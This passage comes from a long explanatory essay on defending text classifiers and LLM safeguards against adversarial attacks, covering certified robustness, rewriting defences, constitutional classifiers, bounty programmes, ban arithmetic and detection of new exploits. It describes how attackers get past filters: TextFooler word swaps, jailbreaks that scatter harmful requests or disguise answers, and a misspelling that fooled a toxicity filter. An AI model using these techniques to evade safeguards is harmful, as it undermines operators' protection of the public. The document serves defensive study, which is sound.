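The 71.3% figure is exact, meaning that the classifier is right on every allowed variant of that share of texts. The other figures in the last column come from a limited search for successful attacks, so a more thorough attacker would lower them.

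The defence lowers ordinary accuracy by 10.1 points on average, ranging from about 4 points on one task to more than 15 on another. An email provider would not accept such a loss for a defence against typos alone. The defence also covers a fairly narrow set of changes. It covers "idiiot", the misspelling that fooled Perspective, but not "i.d.i.o.t", because it allows for only one edit per word and any inserted character must be a letter. It also doesn't cover adding good words to spam, as Lowd and Meek did.

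### Certificates for changed words

Robust encodings are one way to achieve certified robustness, a proof that no change within a defined set can alter the classifier's decision on a given text. Other methods prove this for attacks that replace words with synonyms.

One of them uses interval bounds, which Jia and colleagues applied to word substitutions in 2019. Suppose a spammer may replace "free" (+2.0) with "complimentary" (+1.3) and "winner" (+2.5) with "champion" (+1.9). These words contribute at least 1.3 + 1.9 = 3.2, which is above the toy filter's threshold of 3, so the filter blocks all four versions. The method saves a lot of work on longer texts, because twenty words with ten options each have 10²⁰ combinations, but the bound requires only the lowest weight for each word.

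In a neural network, the interval calculation passes a lowest and highest possible value through every layer, but it treats these values as if they could vary independently. Suppose two units both hold the same number *x*, somewhere between 0 and 1, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The true answer is always 0, but the calculation gives a range from −1 to 1. Such errors build up from layer to layer. Developers can train a network to keep its intervals narrow, but Jones and colleagues found that the bounds became useless for models as large as BERT. They cite a smaller network that another team had certified against up to three replaced characters. It was provably right on 74.9% of short film reviews, compared with 80.7% for robust encodings against a larger set of typos.

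Randomised smoothing avoids this problem because it never looks inside the model. SAFER, a method from 2020, makes many copies of a text, replaces the words in each copy with random picks from lists of similar words, and takes a vote. If *f* is the original classifier and *R*(*x*) the random process that produces the copies, the smoothed classifier *h* chooses the category with the most votes:

$$h(x)=\arg\max_c\;P_{z\sim R(x)}\big(f(z)=c\big)$$

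The proof depends on how much the lists overlap. Suppose that every list has 20 entries, and that a word and any synonym the attacker may use have 19 of these in common. Whichever of the two words appears in the text, the random replacement will come from the same 19 entries 95% of the time. The original and the altered text therefore produce largely the same copies. If *p* is the original share of votes for "spam", *q* is the overlap and the attacker changes *r* words, the new share *p*′ satisfies

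$$p'\ge p-(1-q^{\,r})$$

With *p* = 0.90 and *q* = 0.95, changing three words can remove at most 14.3 percentage points, so at least 75.7% of the votes are still for spam. Spam keeps its majority for up to nine changed words. At ten, the guaranteed share falls to 49.9% and the certificate fails. If the lists overlap by only 80% (*q* = 0.80), the certificate fails at three changed words.

An operator can't test every possible copy, so *p* has to be estimated from a sample. If 900 of 1,000 copies come out as spam, a standard statistical bound (Hoeffding's inequality) gives 99.9% confidence that the true share is at least 84%, which is enough for eight changed words. Smoothing thus works with a model of any size, but each decision may require hundreds of runs of the model.

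The practical results were disappointing. *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite* (Gupta, Blum and colleagues, 2023) tested SAFER on a BERT classifier against TextFooler, an automatic attack that swaps words for near-synonyms. Accuracy under attack rose from 4.8% to 8.7% on one set of short film reviews but fell from 10.7% to 3.7% on another. These results don't contradict the proof, because an attack can use words outside the certified lists and many texts never receive a certificate.

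A different kind of certificate, called erase-and-check, covers text added to the end of a request. Suppose a guard model checks a request and every version with up to 20 tokens cut from the end, and blocks the request if it flags any of them. If the guard model flags the original request, an attacker can't hide it by adding up to 20 tokens to the end, because the original is one of the versions it checks. Each request needs 21 checks, and every check can raise a false alarm. If false alarms were independent, a rate of 1% per check would become 19% per request. The real increase would be smaller because the versions are so similar, but it could still be substantial.

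The main objection to all these certificates is that they cover only predefined changes. A spammer can rewrite "You are a winner, claim your free prize" as "We have put something aside for you and there is nothing to pay". The meaning is the same, but no list of typos or synonyms would turn the first sentence into the second. These methods can't cover every paraphrase, because nobody can write down a rule for which sentences mean the same thing. If the set of covered rewrites is too broad, it will also include harmless texts, which the classifier would then have to treat as spam.

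A certificate also guarantees only that the classifier's decision stays the same, not that it is correct. If the classifier misses a harmful text, it may provably miss every variant of it as well. An attacker whose text is blocked with a certificate can start from a different text, and even robust encodings left 28.7% of the test texts without a proven correct answer. Certificates are therefore most useful when the attacker has to keep the original wording, such as when reposting a banned document, and much less useful when the attacker can write anything that serves the same purpose.

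### Voting on samples of the text

Defences without proofs can cover a wider range of changes. Rusert and Srinivasan (2022), in *Don't sweat the small stuff, classify the rest*, noticed that automatic attacks change as few words as possible, to keep the text readable. Their method, Sample Shielding, separately classifies 100 random samples, each containing 30% of the text, and takes a majority vote.

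If an attack depends on three changed words, only about 3% of the samples will contain the full combination that fooled the classifier, and about a third will contain none of the three. But the same reasoning suggests that sampling would do little to dilute good words scattered throughout a spam message, because they would turn up in the samples in the same proportion as in the full text.

Rusert and Srinivasan assumed that the attacker has an exact copy of the classifier, works on it privately and submits only the finished text. Across three datasets, three classifiers and four attacks, most attacks on unshielded classifiers succeeded more than 80% of the time. Shielding the classifiers by sampling words reduced the success rate to between 13% and 36%. They then tested an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence, by also giving the attacker a copy of the shield. The success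 rate fell further, to between 0% and 15%.

The better-informed attacker did worse because the shield draws new samples every time. On two of the datasets, between 27% and 87% of the altered texts got past the attacker's private copy, but no more than 10% got through when the website classified them again. Most of the apparent successes had depended on a lucky draw. Resampling protects a website against someone who submits a text once, but a spammer who sends the same message to a million people gets a million draws, so even a small chance of success per message matters.

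### Rewriting the text

Gupta and colleagues proposed ATINTER, which uses a separate language model to rewrite every text before classification, so the classifier needs no retraining. They ran the TextFooler attack on a training set and kept the version of the text after each successive change. They then trained the model to turn each altered version back into the original and to leave unaltered texts alone.

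Gupta and colleagues also tested Sample Shielding, on shorter texts than Rusert and Srinivasan used. In the table, every classifier is based on BERT and every attack is TextFooler. The short reviews average 9 words and the news items 44.

| Defence and texts | Attack success before | Attack success after | Ordinary accuracy before | Ordinary accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample Shielding, long film reviews, attacker unaware of it | 99% | 19% | 91.3% | 86.8% |
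| Sample Shielding, long film reviews, adaptive attack | 99% | 6% | 90% | 85% |
| Sample Shielding, short film reviews | 95.2% | 93.4% | 92.4% | 76.8% |
| ATINTER, short film reviews | 95.2% | 76.0% | 92.4% | 92.0% |
| Sample Shielding, news items | 81.8% | 47.4% | 94.9% | 90.8% |
| ATINTER, news items | 81.8% | 27.0% | 94.9% | 94.7% |

Sampling fails on short reviews because 30% of a nine-word review is only about three words, often too few to tell praise from criticism. The results in the last four rows may also somewhat understate its robustness, since Gupta and colleagues put no limit on the attacker's queries, and a persistent attacker will eventually get a random sample that the classifier mislabels.

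ATINTER hardly affects ordinary accuracy, which makes it more practical, but its protection is uneven. Against an attack that uses BERT to choose replacement words, it raised accuracy on the short reviews only from 33.9% to 34.2%. Averaged over five attacks, accuracy on the short reviews rose from 21.9% with a rewriter of 60 million parameters to 45.9% with one of 3 billion. This suggests that today's much larger language models would do better still, though they would need more computation per text. Even the 220-million-parameter version took 95 milliseconds per text, compared with 22 for a defence that only retrains the classifier.

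Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could target the rewriter too. They expect this to be difficult because the attacker never sees its scores, but they didn't test it. The rewriter is another neural network with its own weaknesses, so adding it changes the attack surface but may not shrink it.

Enhos, Wein and Alfeld (2025), in *Minimizing Queries, Maximizing Impact*, replace the rewriter with a dictionary. They attacked film reviews in advance and recorded which word substitutions changed the classifier's decision, such as "brainy" for "brilliant". The defence treats every incoming review as if someone had attacked it. It corrects the spelling, reverses any substitutions in the dictionary, and takes a vote among the classifier's answers for the resulting versions and the original. It treats a tie as evidence of an attack and gives the opposite of the classifier's first answer.

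Against four attacks, the defended classifier had F1 scores between 88.4 and 97.4, and its accuracy on unaltered reviews was 91.9%. It achieved these results while restoring only 22.1% of the words that attackers had changed, presumably because restoring one or two important words is often sufficient.

The defence worked best against TextFooler, the attack that Enhos and colleagues had adapted to build the dictionary. They note that the most effective substitutions differ from one classifier to another, so an operator would have to build a new dictionary for each model. They tested the defence only on classifying English film reviews as positive or negative. The dictionary is in effect a large collection of patches that an operator can prepare in advance, and it shares the main weakness of patching because it can reverse only substitutions that somebody has already found.

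### Revealing less

Operators can also reduce the attack surface by giving attackers less information. The email security company Proofpoint used to include its filter's scores in the headers of delivered messages, where recipients could read them. In 2019, security researchers showed that an attacker could collect these scores, train a copy of the filter and use it to write emails that would score better (CVE-2019-20634).

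An attacker with a private copy of the filter could run the tens of thousands of queries that Lowd and Meek's spammer needed with almost no effort, and a limit on queries would not help. Removing the scores from the headers takes away this easy source of training data without affecting the filter's decisions.

How much protection hiding a model's scores gives depends on the attack. Boucher and colleagues tested a model that judged whether one sentence followed from another or contradicted it. Attackers tried to force a particular answer with up to five imperceptible changes. They succeeded up to 80.0% of the time when they saw the model's scores and up to 79.6% when they saw only its decisions. Hiding the scores would have made almost no difference, but normalising the characters would have stopped most of these attacks.

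Some services can't hide their scores. Perspective's customers, for example, used its toxicity scores to set their own thresholds or to sort comments for human moderators. An operator that keeps its scores secret still reveals its decisions, because people notice when a comment doesn't appear or a model refuses to answer.

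## The view that some exploits will always succeed and must be made costly

Hiding a classifier's scores slows attackers but doesn't stop them. Some operators treat such delay as the main purpose of a defence. They try to make each successful attack slow and expensive, detect it soon afterwards and limit the harm.

### Why its holders do not promise prevention

Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that making any AI model fully robust to jailbreaks is "probably impossible". It published this on June 30, as it prepared to bring Claude Fable 5 back after a short suspension. Anthropic expects people to find many minor jailbreaks and some that unlock a specific harmful behaviour. It wants its classifiers to make success "very costly and high-effort". It still patches jailbreaks, and hopes to find the major ones before malicious users do.

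Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the NIST guide to attacks on AI, give a theoretical reason to be modest about defences. For many tasks, no known learning algorithm is provably secure, so designing defences is "an inherently ad hoc and fallible process". Adding a separate detector for manipulated inputs doesn't avoid the problem, because building a reliable detector is as hard as building a robust classifier. They suggest that application designers can assume some attacks will work and plan for them, for example by giving different models different permissions. They deliberately don't say how much risk is acceptable, since that depends on the use.

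The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reaches a similar conclusion about the hidden instructions used in prompt injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at the centre, argues that language models have no equivalent of the fix web programmers used to protect their databases, which advocates of redesign like to cite. A database handles commands and data differently, whereas a language model only predicts the next token from all the text so far. David C therefore recommends "reducing the likelihood or impact of attacks". For instance, a model that reads emails from strangers should have no more power than a stranger would. If the remaining risk is intolerable, the operator should consider not using a language model.

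Limiting a model's permissions works well when the danger comes from actions the model can take, such as sending money or deleting files, but it does little when the answer itself is dangerous, as with instructions for making a weapon. In those cases the operator depends much more on making the answer hard to get.

### The layers around a model

Anthropic trains its models to refuse dangerous requests, but also runs classifiers outside the model. A spokesperson told SecurityWeek that persuading the model to comply doesn't switch off these classifiers. Separate checks cover the request and the answer, since a request that looks innocent can still produce harmful text.

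The safety margin determines how much an attacker must disguise a request. Suppose clearly harmful requests score at least 0.80. An attacker who lowers a request's score from 0.85 to 0.75 gets past a threshold of 0.80 but not one of 0.50. The lower threshold also blocks harmless requests that score between 0.50 and 0.80.

For Fable 5, Anthropic made the margin much larger than at any previous launch. In cybersecurity, the larger margin blocks a large share of what Anthropic calls "low-risk dual use", such as scanning publicly accessible systems, and sometimes blocks ordinary debugging. It also makes some successful exploits less useful, because an attacker who gets only slightly past the boundary may unlock only a task the operator would have preferred to allow.

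When the classifiers block a request to Fable 5, the user gets a notice and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, handles the request instead. This makes false alarms less annoying, so the operator can use a wider safety margin. The fallback is safe only if the older model lacks the dangerous ability or has adequate safeguards of its own.

Other layers work after the conversation. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes offline monitoring, in which more powerful classifiers look for jailbreaks that the live ones missed. These offline classifiers can be slower and more expensive because no user is waiting. They run too late to block an answer, but they can reveal exploits to patch and accounts to ban. Anthropic also exempts some vetted customers from the live classifiers, which gives people with legitimate needs less reason to look for jailbreaks.

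### Classifiers trained from written rules

The live classifiers grew out of Anthropic's work in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). Sangfor's retraining loop starts with an exploit that has already worked, whereas Anthropic starts with a "constitution", a written list of the kinds of content to block and to allow. A constitution for chemical weapons might forbid help with purifying restricted chemicals but allow explanations of high-school chemistry.

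A language model without safety training writes requests and answers in every category. Software then translates and paraphrases these examples and rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks. A model also invents new attacks from descriptions of old ones. Anthropic adds a large pool of harmless text to limit false alarms. If a new kind of threat appears, staff can change the rules and generate new data.

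Sharma and colleagues trained two classifiers on this material. The input classifier checks the request. The output classifier estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful and updates this score after every token. If the score crosses the threshold, the classifier stops the answer, so users can watch an answer appear as usual instead of waiting for a check at the end.

To test a prototype, the team invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. They had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and an answer counted if it had at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions, but nine contained answers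 to more than six.

The prototype achieved this while refusing about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for a commercial product. The team then built a smaller, less strict version with a constitution covering chemical weapons. It raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 real conversations and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. It blocked more than 95% of automatically generated jailbreaks, compared with 14% for the model's own refusals. This version is usable, but the human attackers spent their thousands of hours on the stricter prototype.

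Sharma and colleagues also replayed a sample of the human attackers' prompts with different layers in place.

| Safeguards in place | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | about 16% |
| Refusal training | about 14% |
| Refusal training and input classifier | 2% |
| Refusal training, input and output classifiers | 0.5% |

Most of the prompts failed even with no safeguards, probably because the attackers had changed their questions so much to get past the classifiers that the answers were no longer useful. The classifiers provided most of the protection against these prompts, and refusal training added little.

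### The public challenge

In February 2025 Anthropic opened a version of the system to the public and invited people to try to get it to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. By Anthropic's count, 339 people got past the classifiers on the first question, but only four did so on all eight. Each of the four needed an estimated 33 hours or more, and the average was 50.

A jailbreak that worked on some questions didn't automatically work on the rest. After seven correct answers, the eighth still took at least three hours. The jailbroken answers also contained fewer key details than an unguarded model's on seven of the eight questions. On the sixth question, for example, successful jailbreaks averaged 6.0 details, compared with 9.6 for the unguarded model. Part of this gap comes from the rules, which let participants move on as soon as an answer passed.

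The challenge shows that universal jailbreaks existed and that finding one took skilled people days of work. It doesn't measure exactly how much work it takes to get past the classifiers in Anthropic's products. The company's later production classifiers were smaller and were designed to raise fewer false alarms, and Anthropic warned that they might be less robust.

### The cheaper 2026 version

Attackers could still get past the 2025 design by scattering a harmful request among harmless material, or by getting the model to phrase its answer so that it looked harmless to a classifier that read it without the question. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, responded with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the request. It was harder to beat but cost 50% more to run.

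Checking in two stages reduces the compute needed. A classifier that uses little compute screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a better classifier. Many false alarms are acceptable in the first stage because it doesn't refuse anything by itself.

In the final version the first stage is a linear probe. As the main model writes, it produces large sets of internal numbers, and the probe multiplies these by weights and adds them up, much as the toy spam filter does with words. The model has already computed the numbers, so the probe costs almost nothing. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, and the final score is a weighted average:

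$$z_{\text{final}}=0.55\,z_{\text{probe}}+0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

In the table, an exploit counts as serious if it produced answers to more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| System | Running cost, older system = 100 | Serious exploits found | Attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
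| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The 3.5% figure is relative to the older classifiers' compute, not the language model's. If the older classifiers added about 23.7% to the model's compute, as the 2025 ones did, the new system adds less than 1%. This reduction is the clearest advance because an operator can now run such a defence on all its traffic.

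The improvement in robustness is less certain. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one serious exploit, which took 30 hours and still didn't get answers to all eight questions. But at the older system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced only 3.7 serious exploits on average. If exploits turn up at random, that same rate would produce one or none about 12% of the time. Bounty hunters also aren't the strongest opponents. None of them found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system without the probe, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

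Attackers who use jailbreaks lose time and also get worse answers. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a set of difficult science questions, on which it normally scored 74.2%. Its score fell to 32.3% when they wrapped the questions in one jailbreak, and to 49% with another. The difference suggests that a patient attacker could find a jailbreak that reduces the quality of the answers less.

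### The arithmetic of attempts and bans

Even a classifier that stops 99% of independent attempts will usually lose to a persistent attacker, who has an 87% chance of at least one success in 200 tries. Now suppose each failed attempt also carries a 5% chance of a ban. On any given attempt the attacker succeeds with probability 0.01 and gets banned with probability 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.0495. Otherwise nothing changes and the attacker tries again. The chance that success comes before a ban is

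$$\frac{0.01}{0.01+0.0495}\approx 0.17$$

The ban rule cuts the attacker's chance of success from 87% to 17% without any improvement in the classifier. It also removes the advantage of persistence, since attackers average only about 17 attempts before they succeed or are banned.

This result depends on the ban being final. If the attacker can open new accounts, five accounts raise the chance of success to 60%, and eleven restore the original 87%. On average, a success takes about six accounts. Each ban therefore sets the attacker back by roughly the effort of opening a new account, which may be a few minutes with a new email address or much more if the operator checks identity documents.

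Attempts also aren't independent, and assuming they are can make the estimated chance of success too high or too low. Suppose one technique in a hundred always works and the others never do. Someone who picks one technique at random and repeats it 200 times has a 1% chance of success, not 87%. Someone who tries a different technique each time will probably do better than 87%. After the first success, repeating the exploit may work almost every time until the operator patches it. An operator can't tell which of these situations applies from the average success rate alone.

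Layered classifiers can miss the same attacks if they learned from the same examples. If two classifiers each miss 5% of attacks and their errors are independent, only 0.25% of attacks get past both. But if the second misses 60% of the attacks that the first one misses, 3% get past both, twelve times as many.

Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of two separate classifiers built from language models were more strongly correlated than those of the probe and one such classifier. Combining the probe with one classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers, even though the probe uses far less compute. These results suggest that adding a different kind of check can be more useful than adding another strong check of the same kind.

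Shared software can also undermine several layers at once. During the 2025 tests, a programming error let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer, which made one report seem to contain a universal jailbreak.

### From attack cost to a risk estimate

An operator who knows that a jailbreak takes 50 hours can't tell from that whether the product is safe enough. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) acknowledges that testers can measure how hard a dangerous ability is to reach, but that relating this difficulty to overall risk needs more research. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes one way to relate the two. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting.

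Their imaginary developer first hires skilled attackers and records how long they take to get answers to a representative set of harmful requests. Because constant bans would interrupt the search, it only tells the attackers when they would have been banned and adds time to their score. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks. If an attacker searches for 20 hours and earns five bans, and each new account takes six hours, the attack would take 50 hours in total.

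The next step estimates how this delay affects people who want to cause harm. Let *a* be the number of attempts a year, *D* the damage from a success, *p*(*t*) the chance of success for someone who spends time *t*, and *f*(*t*) the distribution of how long people are willing to spend. The expected annual damage is

$$R=aD\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f(t)\,dt$$

Safeguards delay progress. If someone needs extra time *E* to evade them, then

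$$p_{\text{guarded}}(t+E)=p_{\text{unguarded}}(t)$$

Suppose that 20 people a year attempt some harmful project and that evading the safeguards takes three months. The chances below are invented, based on an assumed 7% chance of success after nine months with an unguarded model.

| Time people will spend | People a year | No AI | Unguarded AI | Guarded AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 12 | 0% | 1% | 0% |
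| 6 months | 6 | 0.5% | 4% | 1% |
| 12 months | 2 | 2% | 10% | 7% |
| Expected successes a year | | 0.07 | 0.56 | 0.20 |

The unguarded model adds 0.49 expected successes a year and the guarded one adds 0.13, so the safeguards remove about three-quarters of the added risk. Most of the remaining risk comes from the two most determined people, for whom a three-month delay matters least.

Response time matters because safeguards can fail suddenly. Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak that became available after release. With their example settings, the risk took three months to cross the developer's limit, because people still had to do the rest of the project. A developer that always fixes the problem or restricts access within one month would stay below the limit. If a jailbreak could lead to serious harm within days, a month would be too long.

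The paper calls this a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. The model assumes, for example, that a new jailbreak doesn't encourage more people to try. Its main value is that it makes the developer state such assumptions, so others can challenge them.

Anthropic did not calculate a total risk in its 2025 report because it saw no solid real-world statistics to base one on. It did expect highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. It reasoned that such jailbreaks are hard to find and that it can often adjust its classifiers within one to ten days.

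### Does the view excuse weak work?

An operator who says some exploits will always succeed can use that claim to excuse any that do, and the operator usually also decides what counts as failure. Anthropic's policy required safeguards "robust to persistent attempts" at misuse, which the company interpreted as putting significant obstacles in the most likely paths to harm. That interpretation is reasonable, but a company with weaker safeguards could describe them in the same words.

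The software developer Simon Willison was disappointed that Anthropic had set a single universal jailbreak as the goal of the 2025 tests, since a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps. Sharma and colleagues focused on universal jailbreaks because they think an untrained person needs detailed and correct help with many steps. If the chance of a detailed answer is 60% per step, the chance of getting one for all ten steps is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. But this figure holds only if the steps are independent and nobody retries, and an attacker may need help with only one or two of them. Anthropic accepts that its protection is weaker against threats that require only a little guidance.

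People can measure how much time and money an attack takes, which is the best reply to the charge that this view makes excuses. Outside testers can count the hours they need to beat each new release and check whether the number rises or falls. They can also compare prices. Anthropic offered up to $26,000 for a universal jailbreak, or up to $520 an hour for 50 hours of work. If such jailbreaks sold for more on the black market, finders would have a reason to sell them there, and Anthropic lists this as evidence that would make it reconsider the bounty. It is much harder for an operator to make excuses if it publishes such figures and says in advance which results would count as failure.

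The hours measure the effort of discovering an exploit, but someone who copies it may need almost none. Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks therefore has separate scores for how easily an attacker can obtain the technique and how much work it takes to use. A technique that took months of specialist work scores zero for discoverability while it remains confidential and the maximum once someone makes it public.

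## Can defenders find exploits before attackers use them?

An operator can patch an exploit before it does any harm if a tester discovers it and reports it in confidence, but may never hear of one that an attacker discovers first. To find exploits, operators pay people to attack their classifiers, run software that searches for weaknesses, and examine live traffic. All three methods find real exploits, but each misses certain kinds.

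### Paying people to attack

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes what the company gave the two government institutes that tested its classifiers: early prototypes, descriptions of how the safeguards fit together, a list of known weaknesses, the detailed content rules and the classifiers' scores. The testers could also develop an attack on a model with no safeguards and then adapt it to versions with more layers of safeguards.

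The testers found weaknesses before and after release, including several universal jailbreaks. Anthropic patched some individually, but one jailbreak led it to restructure its safeguards to address that whole class of jailbreak. The testers also wrote software that refined a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one.

Such generous access makes sense for finding as many exploits as possible. It is less suitable for measuring how long a real attacker would need, because most attackers start with much less access.

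Bounty programmes attract more testers but give them less information. Anthropic finds that bounties bring in many varied reports, while expert teams are better at complex attacks that require deep technical knowledge. Anthropic's 2025 bounty programme received roughly one report for every 42 hours of work, but none described a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues estimated that participants worked about 4,720 hours in total by dividing usage logs into fixed blocks of time and checking the result against a survey.

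Finding nothing in 4,720 hours is less reassuring than it sounds. If testers find universal jailbreaks at random at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of finding none in *T* hours is

$$P(\text{none})=e^{-\lambda T}$$

This falls to 5% when λ is about 3/*T*. The result is therefore compatible, at the 95% level, with a rate of one universal jailbreak per 1,600 hours. At that rate, attackers who spent a combined 50,000 hours would find about 30. The calculation also assumes that attackers are no more skilled than the bounty hunters and try similar methods.

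### Searching with software

Software can test far more variants than people can. TextFooler, a 2019 attack used to test several of the defences described earlier, removes each word in turn and records how much the classifier's score changes, to find which words matter most. Starting with the most important word, it then tries near-synonyms of the same part of speech and rejects versions whose overall meaning seems to have changed too much.

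Suppose a sentiment classifier is 95% confident that "a dull and lifeless film" is negative. Without "dull" its confidence falls to 60%, without "lifeless" to 80%, and without "film" only to 94%. TextFooler therefore starts with "dull". If replacing it with "muted" lowers the confidence to 58%, TextFooler keeps the change and moves on to "lifeless". If replacing that with "static" lowers the confidence to 44%, the classifier changes its answer and the search ends. The TextAttack library later put TextFooler and similar tools into a common format, so a developer could run many of them on the same classifier.

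It is worth running several attack tools, because each can miss exploits that another finds. Raina and Gales (2023), in *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks*, ran four on classifiers of film reviews. Against a classifier based on BERT, each tool changed the decision on between 64% and 81% of the reviews the classifier had judged correctly, and at least one of the four succeeded on 96%. A developer who had used only TextFooler would have thought 19% of these reviews were safe, but the other three tools could change the decision on about four-fifths of that 19%. Some of these successes would matter little in practice, because the tools' default settings can produce unnatural sentences.

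Running an attack on every text is slow, so Raina and Gales also tried to predict which texts would be easy to attack. They trained small neural networks on the results of TextFooler attacks on three classifiers, then made predictions for a fourth. On film reviews, the predictions had an F1 score of 46, compared with 24 for simply picking the texts with the lowest classifier confidence. The advantage disappeared when they switched to a different attack tool. How easy a text was to attack with one tool was barely related to how easy it was with the other, with rank correlations between 0.03 and 0.17, where 1 is perfect agreement. A developer can therefore predict a new classifier's weaknesses to a known attack, but not to an unknown one.

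Software can also look for the causes of errors. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) describe doing this for OpenAI's moderation classifier in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*. They deleted tokens from each training text for as long as the classifier's score stayed above 0.8. This cut the average text from 722 characters to 16, leaving the part the decision depended on. About 97% of what remained really was harmful. The other 3% revealed several faults, including that full stops affected the score and that the model handled disguised spellings badly. People testing the classifier by hand then noticed that the "#" sign raised its hate score, probably because many of the hateful training examples were tweets.

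### Unusual texts in live traffic

Testers and search tools have to guess what attackers will do. Live traffic contains actual attacks, but they are mixed in with a huge number of harmless texts.

Sangfor looks for texts in its customers' traffic that differ in meaning from everything in its guard model's training data. An embedding model turns each conversation into a list of numbers, and the cosine similarity of two such lists is close to 1 when the texts are similar. The novelty score of a conversation *x* is its average distance from the ten most similar training samples, *x*₁ to *x*₁₀:

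$$s(x)=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}\bigl(1-\cos(x,x_i)\bigr)$$

Suppose an ordinary banking question has a similarity of 0.9 to five of its ten nearest samples and 0.8 to the other five. The distances are 0.1 and 0.2, which average to a score of 0.15. A request for gambling tips, sent before the model has learned about gambling, might have a similarity of 0.6 to six samples and 0.5 to four. Its score is (6 × 0.4 + 4 × 0.5)/10 = 0.44.

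To set the threshold, the system scores every training sample against the rest of the training data and takes the 99th percentile of the scores. If the threshold is 0.35, the system keeps the gambling request and ignores the banking question. About 1% of traffic, or 10,000 conversations per million, would exceed the threshold even if nothing had changed. The system therefore groups similar conversations and passes only clusters of at least 30 to the blue team, which decides whether each cluster is a new type of harm, a harmless change in what customers ask about, or noise. The system recalculates the threshold after every round of retraining, so a subject the model has already learned no longer seems new.

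Because of the cluster rule, an attacker who uses an exploit only a few times will probably go unnoticed. An attacker can also avoid detection by writing on a familiar subject, where the nearest training samples are close and the score is low. Sangfor doesn't rely on the score to find new jailbreak techniques, which Ming and colleagues consider too varied for reliable automatic detection. Even for new types of harm, it relies mainly on customer reports.

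In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) tried to detect jailbreaks automatically. Their guard model calculates the average position of the safe training texts and of the unsafe ones, then measures how far a new text is from each average, adjusting for how widely the training texts vary. It treats a text far from both averages as a possible new attack and retrains on it. In their tests, it detected 95.5% of the jailbreaks it had not seen before, and 96.8% of the texts it flagged were new jailbreaks. The method assumes that new attacks look unusual, as jailbreaks that encode a request or wrap it in program code usually do.

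Ming and colleagues tested AdaptiveGuard on Sangfor's six threats. Its detector flagged none of the texts for two of them, false territorial claims and dangerous safety advice, because the texts used ordinary language and only their content was harmful. The guard model therefore never retrained on those texts. Its F1 score on the territorial claims was 18.80, compared with 98.98 for the Sangfor model trained to handle them. For the other four threats, the detector flagged only 20% to 60% of the texts.

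Measuring distance from an average may be part of the problem. If half the training texts lie near 0 on a line and half near 10, their average is about 5. A text at 5 is unlike any training text, but its distance from the average is close to zero. Sangfor's score would flag this text because it compares each text with individual neighbours. That doesn't prove the score would have found the two missed threats without help from customers, and the comparison comes from the team that built the competing system.

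### Choosing which texts to read

Markov and colleagues at OpenAI used their classifier to choose which texts people should label, an approach known as active learning. They selected some production texts at random, some because they scored high, and some because they scored near 0.5, where the model was least certain. In an experiment, they scored 500,000 texts per round and selected about 2,000. Around 40% of the selected texts were harmful, compared with 3.4% of a random selection. Hateful threats, the rarest category, made up 0.67% of the selected texts, compared with 0.03% of the random selection.

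This is an efficient way to collect harmful examples, but most of them are texts the classifier already suspects. A successful exploit gives a harmful text a low score, and only the random part of the selection reliably samples low-scoring texts. Reading random texts is the least biased way to look for misses, but it also takes the most work. If one text in 100,000 uses a particular exploit, a random sample of 2,000 has only a 2% chance of containing it.

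### Patterns across many queries

Searching for an exploit leaves traces that using a finished one doesn't. Lowd and Meek's spammer sent thousands of nearly identical messages, which an office worker wouldn't do, to find words that make a filter more likely to let spam through. An operator can store a compact summary of each account's recent texts, count the near-copies and investigate accounts with too many. This can reveal an attack before it succeeds, even if every message seems harmless on its own.

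The same idea applies when someone splits a harmful project into many innocent-looking requests. Anthropic is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, partly to detect such patterns, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 risk report* (2026). For business customers that don't allow it to keep their data, the company has released a tool that looks for misuse spread across many requests while the conversations stay in the customer's own cloud (Kovacs, *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*, 2026).

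Attackers can avoid this kind of detection by spreading their queries over many accounts. It also can't catch someone who searches for exploits on a private copy of the classifier or uses a ready-made exploit.

### A second judge

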